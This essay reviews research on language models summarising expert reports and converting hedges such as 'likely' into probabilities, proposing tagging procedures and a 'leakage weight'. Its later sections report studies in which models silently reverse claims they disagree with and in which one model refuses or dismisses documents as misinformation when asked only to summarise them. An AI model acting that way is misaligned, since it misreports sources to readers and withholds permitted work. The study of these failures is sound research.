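Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee count any broadening of a claim as an error, even if the broader claim is reasonable. An abstract is among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper. The same scientists routinely go further in the discussion section, because readers want to know what the results mean. Grawitch thinks a summary should also do some of this interpretation, and that the study therefore measures how closely summaries follow a text and cannot show that readers end up with false beliefs.

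Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes justified and useful, and they did not try to judge which ones were. They argue that scientists may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it, and that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what is in the text.

For an imputed probability, Peters and Chin-Yee are right, however sensible the broader claim might be. For an own forecast, Grawitch's point has more force, because a reader may reasonably infer more than the authors wrote. But a summariser who strengthens "probably" because the collapse really does look certain has introduced prior leakage before anyone reads off a number. (Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's belief in a scientific claim and its changes to the claim's certainty.)

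Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably broaden its claims. Grawitch acknowledges that this tests only one article. In Belem's study, which provides evidence about certainty but not scope, the newer models still changed the certainty of a large share of sentences. It is reasonable to expect that the rates in the 2025 study are out of date for current models, but not that the problem has gone away.

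### How human summarisers compare

The alternative to a model's summary is usually a human one. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion, while the odds of one were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Belem and colleagues applied their judge to news stories written by people and found a change of certainty in 24%, against 44 to 75% for the models' news-style rewrites. This comparison isn't fair, because the journalists had other aims and more background information, but it suggests that the models were not just copying the habits of the average science reporter.

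*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, notes that in several studies people preferred model summaries to human ones, and that the models' summaries contained fewer invented facts. Neither result is good evidence that models preserve hedges, because a summary with no invented facts can still leave out "probably".

People sometimes understate and sometimes overstate the certainty of the findings they report. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, examined 1.1 million pairs of matching findings from papers and the media. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate those from limitations sections. The certainty scores came from one of the older programs that Belem's team later found unreliable for small differences, so the pattern needs checking with a better tool.

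The IPCC's reports are a closer parallel to a ministry's work. Its lead authors and member governments condense a long Technical Summary into a Summary for Policymakers, which newspapers then report. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, compared about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six assessments since 1990 and from ten US and UK news outlets. At both steps, claims moved toward the more severe end of the scientific range while staying inside it. Most of this shift came from emphasising the higher figures in a range, and less from dropping expressions of uncertainty. A summary could distort a forecast in the same way if an expert put the chance of collapse at 50 to 80% and the summary said "as high as 80%".

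The effect was small but consistent. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC's use of extreme scenarios, reports the sizes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* On a scale from −2 to +2, the average shift in the IPCC's own summaries was 4 to 13% of the maximum, or at most about 0.26 points. News coverage added another 5 to 9%.

Three language models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), not human readers, scored the pairs. All three sets of scores showed a shift in the same direction, although Gemini's were consistently lower. Models with similar training could share a bias, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that raised the certainty of hedged sentences in Belem's tests. The study is good evidence about human summarising only if these models score severity accurately.

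### Summarising reports that disagree

When a model summarises several documents at once, it also has to represent the balance among them. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* They used film reviews because the website Rotten Tomatoes publishes the percentage of critics who liked each film alongside a short summary by its staff. A separate program scored how favourable each summary was. GPT-4's summaries matched the critics well. The correlation between the summaries' scores and the percentages was 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for the staff.

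The researchers then deleted some of the positive or negative reviews of films that had divided the critics and had the models summarise the rest. GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68. The verdicts in the models' summaries generally changed too little unless the mix of reviews changed a great deal. They also tended to differ when the same reviews were in a different order. With expert reports, a model like this might still write that "experts expect a collapse" after half of the pessimistic reports had been withdrawn, or might produce a different conclusion when the same reports were reordered.

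Medical evidence is a harder test. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 expert reviews and asked 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model matched the experts' conclusion 62% of the time. Models were less accurate when fewer of the studies agreed with the experts' conclusion, and they were not sceptical enough of weak studies. Stronger models have appeared since, but the pattern is worrying for anyone using a model to summarise conflicting reports of uneven quality.

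Summaries are especially likely to lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that models tend to under-represent them when summarising public opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models can do better. It used the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, in which critics openly disagreed about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. GPT-5 could describe the majority and minority views when it combined the reviews directly, but a small Llama model scored 1.2 out of 10 for preserving contrasts.

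The researchers then divided the work. One model extracted each critic's opinion of the plot, the performances and so on, a fixed rule merged the opinions, and the small Llama model only put the result into words. Its score rose to 6.4. Another language model gave these scores, but the researchers also checked 50 films themselves and found similar results. The small model had apparently struggled more with weighing the opinions than with writing about them.

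DeYoung and colleagues instead propose generating several summaries and keeping the one whose verdict is closest to the average of the sources, or giving no summary if none is close. This improved the results for film reviews. For probabilities the method is nearly circular, because the ministry would have to read a number from every report to choose the best summary, and would then no longer need the summary to get the number.

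### Extracting the forecast instead

The ministry could instead copy out the sentences that contain the forecast and read the number from those. Lehner and colleagues did something similar, listing each document's forecasts in nearly the original wording. Exact copying also lets a simple program confirm that every extracted sentence appears in the report, whereas checking a paraphrase takes judgment.

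DeYoung's experiments offer some support. One of the older systems tested builds its summaries entirely from sentences in the reviews, and the order of the reviews doesn't affect them. When the researchers changed the mix of reviews, its summaries followed the change more closely than any other system's, with a correlation of 0.80 against GPT-4's 0.68. Aghaebe and colleagues note that such summaries are often repetitive and jump between topics, but this matters little to someone who only wants a probability.

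An extract can still distort a report, even if it copies each sentence exactly. If an extractor copies "the truce is likely to fail" from page 2 but misses "unless the customs talks resume" on page 9, the resulting probability will be wrong. The extract therefore needs to include the forecast, the definition of the event, the deadline, any conditions, the statement of confidence and any dissent. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a test that flags a claim if at least one source document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The ministry could run this test on the main claims in an extract to check whether a dissenting passage is missing.

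If a report builds its case over several pages and never states a likelihood, the reader needs those pages. Irrelevant material is still worth removing, because Polzak and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as the input grew longer. A model asked for its own forecast also needs the report's analysis, not only the sentences that state a forecast.

Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much an AI summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover it, and that tools should report both. A ministry's tool could put a page reference beside each extracted sentence and note that the extract contains, say, 12 of the report's 340 sentences. A summary can still help a busy official decide which reports to read. If the ministry also wants to take probabilities from summaries, it should first have some readers estimate them from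 the full text of a sample of reports and others from the summaries, then compare the estimates.

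## Reading hedges as numbers

After a ministry finds the sentence containing a forecast, it has to turn a phrase such as "likely to fail" into a probability. This is easiest when the reader has no opinion about the claim. For example, if Maria thinks it "likely" that her boss has two pets, a stranger can estimate the probability only from that word. Large language models handle this version of the task well, with a few consistent exceptions.

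### Single words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", without a surrounding sentence. The models answered ten times for each expression, rating from 0 to 100 how likely an event described that way was to happen. The researchers compared the ratings with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled.

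On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people, and their ratings matched people's almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 and people at about 37. The models' ratings also varied more from one model to another for "possible" than for any other word.

The models read most of the other words slightly too high. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models read these two words about five points too high on average. The same calculation gives just under four points for "probable" and "improbable" and just over one for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The shift may be a little larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

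A shift of five percentage points is small compared with the disagreement among people. But the shift is always upward, so averaging many reports will not remove it. It matters most for rare events. A ministry that reads 0.10 as 0.15 will prepare for 50% more coups than its analysts expect.

The human studies are more than 35 years old, so part of the gap could come from a change in how people use the words. Newer data show little sign of rapid change. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes differences of only about 3% between older and younger adults' estimates, and between Americans' and Britons' estimates.

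The researchers also tried asking each model to explain its number. Most models' answers became steadier but stayed too high. A few models gave confused answers. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50, and once at 90. Instead of rating "almost certain", another small model estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt it had received. Explanations do not make the numbers more accurate, but an official can use them to spot mistakes like these.

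### From number to word and back

In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a word that described it. They then gave the model its own word in a separate query and asked for a number. If a model turned 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error was 5 points. Each model made 150 of these round trips.

The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only nine evenly spaced phrases will be off by at least 2.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models did worse than a program that always answered 50, which would have an average error of 25.

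These errors matter if a ministry's software passes forecasts from one step to the next in words. Suppose one model reads a report as 0.70 and writes "likely" in a briefing. A second model that reads the briefing may arrive at a different number, even if neither model has made an obvious mistake. Storing the number alongside the word avoids this.

A low round-trip error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that called a 30% chance "likely", and read "likely" as 30%, would have no round-trip error on that word but would misread any expert who used it to mean more than 50%.

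### Words in a neutral sentence

Experts use hedges such as "likely" in sentences, and a reader has to work out what the expert meant. In 2024, Belem and colleagues tested this with sentences in which a named person "believes it is likely" that something is true. They wrote 60 neutral statements and combined them with 14 expressions of uncertainty. They asked 94 people how probable the named person thought each statement was, then put the same questions to ten language models.

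The main score is the chance that an answer matches that of a randomly chosen participant, with all answers in steps of five points. Someone who gave the most popular answer for each expression would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, while Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%. Seven of the ten models matched the population's typical reading significantly better than individuals did. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored lowest, at 11.1% and 8.1%.

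A second measure gave similar results. The average person's readings were 8.9 points from the population's mean, compared with 4.1 for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4. All these models are now old, but the newer ones in Petridis's study also tracked human averages closely, so the ability does not seem limited to one generation.

A model can score higher than a person without understanding Maria better. Suppose a colleague knows that Maria says "likely" whenever she thinks the odds are slightly better than even. The colleague would answer 55%, which is right about Maria but scores badly because the score is based on typical readings, and most people would choose a higher number. A typical reading is a sensible default for a ministry that knows nothing about an author's habits, but an official who has read the same embassy's reports for ten years may do better.

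### Ten identical answers from one reader

In Belem's study, the models' answers clustered on a few numbers, while people's answers to the same question varied widely. Raising the temperature setting made most models' answers more varied, but not GPT-4's.

This narrow spread shows that the model is consistent, not that people agree on what the words mean. A ministry official who runs a model ten times on Report B and gets 0.70 every time might wrongly conclude that the meaning of "likely" is settled. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces a survey in which people's median for "likely" was 70%, with a spread of about 11 points either side, and their median for "improbable" was 10%, with a spread of about 17 points. A model could give the same answer every time for each word, and its user would not learn that people disagree more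 about "improbable" than about "likely".

Even the average human reading of "possible" is misleading. Petridis and colleagues describe people as split between readings near 0 and near 50%. If a quarter of readers took the word to mean 4% and the rest 48%, the average would be 37%, a number that none of them gave. A model that always answers 51% is close to only one group's reading. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people's readings of "possible" ranged from 17 to 89%.

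Asking a model for a range may not help. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) study how to get models to express uncertainty about their own answers when a single probability cannot capture it. A ministry, however, needs to know how much human readers would differ over someone else's phrase. It can survey readers, or it can ask the model to estimate the lowest and highest answers that ten careful readers would give and check those estimates against real readers' answers.

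### Context and language

The probability people attach to a word depends on the setting. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, readers took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described a risk of deafness than when it described an equally common risk of insomnia. They also gave higher numbers to the same phrase when it described a frequent event. Writers also hedge more when they address someone senior.

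Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested what probabilities models gave to 17 phrases in several kinds of sentence and compared the results with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the phrases. The two agreed on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", and differed most on the phrases in between. People put "likely" at about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it at about four-fifths, according to *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, Ballon's summary from the researchers' institute.

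For Report B, a reading of 0.80 instead of 0.70 would raise the implied likelihood ratio from 5.4 to 9.3.

However, Tang's results probably overstate how badly GPT-4 reads the word. One of the prompts gives the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asks "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?", which requests the model's own forecast. Some of the longer sentences concern claims for which a model is bound to have its own estimate, such as whether the moon landing was a hoax. Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, used neutral statements, and found GPT-4 close to the human average. A ministry should also ask what the speaker believed.

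The setting still affected the answers in ways that belief does not easily explain. When Tang and colleagues used sentences about "he" or "she", the models' answers varied less, and for several phrases they gave the same number in every sentence. The subject's gender made almost no difference.

For most phrases, the GPT models gave similar answers in English and Chinese. But their median readings of "highly likely" differed by 10 points between the two languages, and their readings of "we doubt" differed by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed by 40 points from the survey of English speakers on "we doubt". Translation may be partly responsible, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". If so, a sentence saying that a ceasefire will probably hold could be translated as saying it will probably fail. A ministry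 that receives reports in several languages should check the phrases in each language separately, ideally with readers who speak it.

### When the model is the one hedging

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gaps between models and people in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" has a value of 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people, and "likely" has a value of zero, compared with 0.66. On a quick reading, these figures suggest that GPT-4o cannot understand ordinary English.

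The researchers had GPT-4o answer questions and express its uncertainty in words, then recorded whether each answer was correct. An algorithm found the number for each phrase that best predicted correctness. A low value for "very likely" therefore means that GPT-4o's answers tended to be wrong when it used that phrase. Because the researchers did not ask GPT-4o what the words mean, the value does not show how it would read "very likely" in an embassy's report.

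The same distinction applies to people. A colleague may understand that "very likely" means about 85% and still be wrong most of the time when they use it. Knowing how often the colleague is wrong would help someone decide whether to trust their answers, but it wouldn't show how the colleague interprets other people's reports.

A ministry that used GPT-4o's fitted values to read Report B would turn "likely to fail" into a probability of zero. For their comparison, Duan and colleagues also compiled human values for 115 phrases from earlier research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. Such a table can help convert phrases that official scales leave out.

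### Three procedures on one passage

Report B contains the statements "The truce is likely to fail in the next twelve months" and "we cannot rule out a late settlement". A ministry could convert them into probabilities in three ways.

| Procedure | Result for Report B |
|---|---|
| Look up the phrase in an official table | 0.55–0.80 (US), 0.60–0.90 (NATO) or above 0.66 (IPCC) |
| Let the model read the passage and give a number | One number, perhaps 0.70 or 0.80 depending on the model |
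| Have the model tag the phrase, then look up a range from human surveys | "Likely", failure within twelve months: 0.70, with a range of 0.59–0.81 |

An official table gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check it. It is the right choice when the authors followed the scale, but the research institute may not have used one, and even analysts who are supposed to use one may not have it in mind. An analyst with experience of thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the US framework, although analysts constantly wrote "likely" and "unlikely".

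A free reading can handle wording that no table contains, such as Report C's "somewhat more likely than not", which a model can convert to 0.60. It can also take account of the surrounding argument. But an official who sees only 0.80 cannot tell whether that number came from a strong reading of "likely", the customs dispute, or an assumption that ceasefires usually fail.

Tagging separates the language task from the choice of number. The model copies out the hedged phrase and records which event it describes, the period, any conditions and any statement of confidence. A simple program then looks up the phrase's probability range in a table. An official can check each tag against the report and change the table without running the model again.

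The tag must record which event the phrase applies to. If the institute had written that the truce is "unlikely to hold", the program would need to look up "unlikely", find 0.20, and subtract it from one to get a 0.80 chance of failure. If the tagger attached "unlikely" to failure instead, the program would return a 0.20 chance of failure. In Report B, "cannot rule out" applies to a settlement, so the program should not average it with "likely" as if both described a collapse.

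Tagging works less well when a report's argument implies a probability that no phrase states. It also ignores the effects of severity and frequency that Ulmer and colleagues describe, unless someone builds a separate table for each kind of event. None of the studies above compared the three procedures directly, so the main argument for tagging is that it is easy to check. It would be reasonable to use tagging wherever the report contains a recognisable phrase, and elsewhere a free reading with a note telling the user that the number is the model's interpretation. If an official table applies, the program can use it instead of the survey data.

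### Phrases that do not give a number

Some common phrases, such as "We cannot rule out a collapse this year", will produce a misleading number under any of these procedures. Taken literally, this one excludes only a probability of zero. Readers usually infer more, because a writer who thought collapse likely would have said so, and one who thought it very remote would not have mentioned it. This suggests a range from perhaps 0.01 to 0.50, but the limits are guesses. A model that treated the phrase as the models in Petridis's study treated "possible" would return about 0.50 for an event that the writer might put at 0.05. Unless the report gives more detail elsewhere, the model should output "no forecast made" and attach the sentence, so that the minister knows the writer raised the possibility.

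The sentence "We have moderate confidence that the risk of collapse will rise" gives a direction but no level, like Stastny and Lehner's passage about a country "more at risk" of violence. If the report also gives the current risk as 0.30, the program can return an interval above 0.30, but otherwise there is no forecast to extract.

Confidence statements are hard to interpret even in carefully edited reports. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses a US intelligence estimate that judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The estimate's sentence contains no likelihood phrase, and its "will not" implies certainty about the future. A program should record an unqualified prediction that Iran would not have the capability, record the confidence as high, and leave the exact probability open.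 If it turned "high confidence" into a 0.90 probability that Iran would have the capability, it would reverse the judgment.

The 2007 estimate on Iran also expressed "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable fissile material. Arms Control Wonk (2008) asks how evidence that inspires so little confidence could make something probable. A tagger can leave this question open, return 0.70 for "probably", record the low confidence separately, and warn the user that the two are hard to reconcile.

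No single rule works for every double hedge. For "We believe the truce will probably fail", Kent's advice to ignore "we believe" gives 0.70. Duan and colleagues cite research showing that listeners tend to average several probability terms, and averaging the survey values for "we believe" and "probably" gives 0.73. The difference is too small to matter. But averaging fails when one hedge modifies the other. In "It is certainly likely that the truce will fail", the writer is sure that failure is likely, which still means about 0.70. Averaging "certain" and "likely" gives 0.85.

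"It is possible that collapse is now likely" is even harder to read as a number. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people use nested hedges like this to convey something different from a single hedge. Here the experts seem unsure whether the probability has reached 0.70 or is still much lower. Averaging "possible" and "likely" would produce a number near 0.55, which might match neither case. The program should return "no single forecast" and quote the sentence.

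A phrase can also be clear about likelihood but omit the period. Suppose Report A had said only that the ceasefire "will probably break down", and assume the risk is constant over time. If the embassy meant the next three years, a 0.70 chance over the whole period means a 0.33 chance in the first year. If it meant five years, the first-year chance is 0.21. If it meant six months, the chance over a full year is 0.91. The constant rate is a simplification, but the example shows why a model should not silently fill in "within a year" just because the question contains those words. If the report's title or another passage supplies the period, the program can use it. If it is clear only that the forecast covers at least a year, 0.70 is an upper limit on the one-year chance, and the output is an interval from 0 to 0.70.

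An interval is worth returning when it could affect the decision. If the ministry would fund the monitors at any probability above 0.20, "above 0.30" settles the matter, but "0 to 0.70" does not. "No forecast made" is appropriate when no outcome would count against the expert report. Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, recalls reading an analysis of a foreign election after the result was known and still being unable to tell whether it was right.

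The software should treat "no forecast made" as a missing value, not as 0.50. Adding a fourth ceasefire report at 0.50 would lower the average from 0.67 to 0.63, as though its authors had judged the odds to be even. An official may also be able to replace the missing value with a real one. Kejriwal, a coauthor of Tang's study, suggests in Ballon's article that an AI system should ask what a vague word means, or at least show how it has interpreted it. If the report came from one of the ministry's own embassies, an official can ask the embassy for a number.

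## Whether the model's own beliefs change the reading

A model can read "likely" well in a sentence about Maria's boss's pets partly because it has no prior belief about the pets. A ministry's reports concern wars, elections and epidemics, and a model usually does have prior beliefs about those, in that it will give a probability if asked. If those beliefs affect the reading, Report A's 0.70 will move toward the model's own 0.10, which is called prior leakage. Experiments have found prior leakage with facts that models reliably recall, but there is less evidence about forecasts, where nobody knows the answer yet.

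### The same hedge on true and false statements

In the second half of their 2024 study, Belem and colleagues tested whether a model's own beliefs affect how it reads hedges. They wrote a true statement and a false one for each of 30 easy trivia questions. For example, someone might believe it is "likely" that the capital of Peru is Lima, or that it is some other city. The model still had to judge how probable the speaker thinks the statement is, so its answer should be the same for both.

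The six models that had matched people best gave readings that were, on average, 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. People's readings differed much less. The researchers repeated the test with 400 statements based on school science questions, and every model except the small Gemma 2B showed a significant gap, from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B had this gap even though it had been one of the better models at interpreting hedges in neutral statements.

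An ordinary accuracy score can miss this problem. GPT-4's average reading of each phrase differed from people's by 4.6 points on the neutral statements and only 3.8 points on the trivia. That score averages the true and false statements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Repeated runs don't remove the gap. When the researchers used the probabilities a model assigned to many possible answers, instead of only its top answer, the gap was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

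The gap also depended heavily on the phrase. For "uncertain", most models were close to the average gap of 5.7 points, but for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People disagree about what "possible" means, and a plausible explanation is that the models used their beliefs to choose between its meanings. If so, leakage will be worst for vague phrases, where readers are also least likely to notice it.

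Belem and colleagues attribute the gap to weak theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else believes. More recent work suggests this can't be the whole explanation. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how models handle stories in which a character's belief is false. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, they found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components behave similarly when the representation is a photograph, which involves no mind. Models can therefore keep a belief separate from the facts in a simple story. A hedge may be harder because it fits a range of numbers, and the model's own belief can influence which one it picks.

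All the models in the 2024 study are now old. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 newer ones, but they presented each word without a statement, so their test couldn't show whether a model's beliefs about a statement change how it reads the word. The best recent evidence comes from a different task.

### Documents that contradict the model

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise documents in one sentence. They created 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim. For example, one might report that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. If a model summarised only the first faithfully, the change in the claim must have been the cause.

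Another language model judged whether each summary kept the claim at its original strength. Summaries that did so counted as faithful, even if they added a separate note of disagreement. To check the judge, five people labelled 100 summaries, and their majority verdict on whether each was faithful matched the judge's every time.

The team tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models), some from intermediate stages of training. Every one was less faithful to documents that contradicted its beliefs. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points for a small model without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the gap for six of the models, both when they summarised directly and when they first reasoned step by step.

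| Model | Faithful when it agrees | Faithful when it disagrees | Gap, direct | Gap, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

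Larger models in a family generally had larger gaps. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs and detect conflicts more reliably. A ministry therefore can't assume that a more capable model will report experts' views more faithfully.

The gap doesn't distinguish refusals from reversed claims. Among documents with harmful or prejudiced claims that it disagreed with, Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Refusals made up more than half of all its unfaithful responses to opposing documents. A refusal is inconvenient, but it doesn't mislead anyone. One version of Tulu 3 70B silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of the same documents, so its reader would believe the opposite of what the source claimed.

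Much of the problem appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. During this stage, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points in Tulu 3 70B, which had already learned from example answers. It grew from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the 8B version and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo 3 7B. A further stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, did not close the gap in any family. When the researchers changed the preference pairs to mark faithful summaries of disagreeable documents as better, the gap in one model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

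Safety training explains only part of this. Removing the safety examples made a model more faithful to harmful claims but slightly less faithful to false facts and wrong mathematics. In those last two cases, the model seems to rely on its world knowledge, and that kind of leakage matters more for a forecast about a ceasefire.

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for some models and narrowed it for others. Claude Sonnet's gap barely changed, but it became much less faithful both to documents it agreed with and to those it disagreed with. After reasoning, it was faithful to only 42.4% of the first group and 10.3% of the second. It often argued that a document was misinformation, or treated it as satire or a thought experiment. The documents were invented, so some suspicion was reasonable, and genuine embassy reports might provoke less. But the task was to report what each document claimed,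 even if the document was fictional.

The researchers also asked the models for the document's main conclusion in its own words, much as a ministry might to avoid distorted summaries. Most of the open models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet's gap rose to 45.4 points. Checking the extract against the report would catch altered wording, but it wouldn't recover a sentence that the model had refused to copy.

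### What contested subjects suggest about forecasts

About a third of the document pairs covered contested subjects, such as whether immigration lowers wages or whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness. For these pairs, the gap was within five points of zero for every model. With direct prompts, every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the documents making the opposing claim. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it has a confident belief of its own.

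This is encouraging for a ministry, because nobody yet knows whether the ceasefire will collapse. But it applies mainly to direct prompts. When Claude Sonnet reasoned before answering, it was faithful to only about a third of the contested documents. Its gap stayed near zero because it was about equally unfaithful to both sides.

A forecast also falls between the cases in this study. A model that gives collapse a probability of 0.10 has a view, but holds it far less firmly than the belief that the Earth orbits the Sun. This forecast will cause some leakage if the pull on a reading grows steadily with the strength of the belief, but none if the pull begins only near certainty. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it inferred the strength of a model's beliefs from the subject of each claim. Models probably firmly reject some of the contested claims, such as the claim that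 the Armenian genocide is exaggerated. Models may have reported these claims faithfully because they treat political and historical claims as positions to attribute to someone.

The test was also too coarse to detect small shifts. Its sources stated their claims without hedges or probabilities, and the judge checked whether summaries changed or weakened those claims. The test could not have shown whether a model that wrote a faithful summary would still read "likely" as 0.65 instead of 0.70.

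Real documents might produce milder distortions than these templates did. The team tested seven models on 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With direct prompts, 37 to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but the models nearly always softened the claim. Only two of all 4,592 responses silently reversed it. The posts had no true counterparts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this came from disagreement and how much from ordinary mistakes. If belief also softens forecasts, the effect will be harder to spot than a reversal, because changing "probably" to "possibly" looks like caution.

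### Which wordings models accept

The wording of a claim affects how readily a model accepts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, replaced the correct answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one and worded each false claim in 19 ways. A model might read "The capital of France is London", "My brother believes the capital of France is London" or the same claim with a reference to the World Factbook. It then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about Paris and one about London. The researchers counted it as following the text only if it rejected Paris and accepted London. They used only facts that the model had answered correctly without the false claim.

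Across 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, text was more persuasive than average when it used formal language, appeals to authority, commands such as "Remember that", emotional appeals or the tone people use with small children. Reports of someone's belief, rhetorical questions and weak wording such as "might be" were less persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the text less often than smaller ones, while the Qwen models trained to follow instructions were fairly easy to persuade at every size.

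These questions are about the world rather than the speaker, so a model that reads "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and still answers "Paris" is correct. The results are therefore evidence of what a model itself forecasts after reading a report, and only indirectly of how it interprets the report.

Expert reports combine features from both lists. Report A comes from an authority, an embassy, and has a formal tone, but it also says "probably". Du and colleagues varied one feature at a time, so their results don't show which would matter more. Weak wording should have less influence on a model's own forecast, because a source that writes "might" offers less evidence. It should lower an imputed probability only because it expresses a lower probability. If a model also uses its own opinion to make up for weak wording, leakage will be greater for tentative reports than for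 firm ones. The very large gap for "possible" in the 2024 study fits this pattern.

### A weight for the leak

A ministry can describe leakage with one number, the leakage weight *w*:

log odds of the reading = (1 − *w*) × log odds of the report + *w* × log odds of the model's own forecast

If *w* is 0, the model returns the probability the report implies. If *w* is 1, it returns its own forecast regardless of the report. For Report A, the implied probability of 0.70 has log odds of 0.85, and the model's forecast of 0.10 has log odds of −2.20. With a *w* of 0.25, the reading has log odds of 0.75 × 0.85 − 0.25 × 2.20 = 0.09, which is a probability of 0.52, so the embassy's "probably" is read as roughly even odds. Report C would fall from 0.60 to 0.44, so the monitors would appear to expect the ceasefire to hold.

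Averaging the three reports would not help, because the same belief has shifted each reading in the same direction. The average would be 0.49 instead of 0.67, and the three numbers would look like three separate opinions.

The true-versus-false results give a rough idea of how large *w* might be. Suppose a model gives each true statement a 99% chance and each false one a 1% chance, and the hedge means 50%. The gaps that Belem and colleagues measured then imply the following weights. The last column shows the effect of each weight on Report A.

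| Gap between true and false statements | Implied *w* | Reading of Report A |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 points (average of six models) | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 17.3 points (Llama 3 70B, science statements) | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 49.5 points (the word "possible") | 0.24 | 0.53 |

By this calculation, a *w* of 0.25 is pessimistic for a clear word such as "probably" but realistic for "possible", at least with the older models. The calculation assumes that the pull is proportional to the log odds of the model's belief. If mild doubt pulled as hard as near-certainty, the weights for forecasts would be larger than those calculated here.

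To estimate *w* for its own system, the ministry needs three numbers. It can get the model's own forecast by asking about the event in a fresh session, without the report. In another session, it gives the model the report and asks what the authors think. The sessions should be separate because a model that has just written "0.10" may be influenced by that number, which is the objection Mandel raised to asking human readers for their own forecast first. The third number is a reference reading, such as the average of several careful people's readings of the same passage. The weight is then

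*w* = (log odds of reference − log odds of reading) / (log odds of reference − log odds of own forecast)

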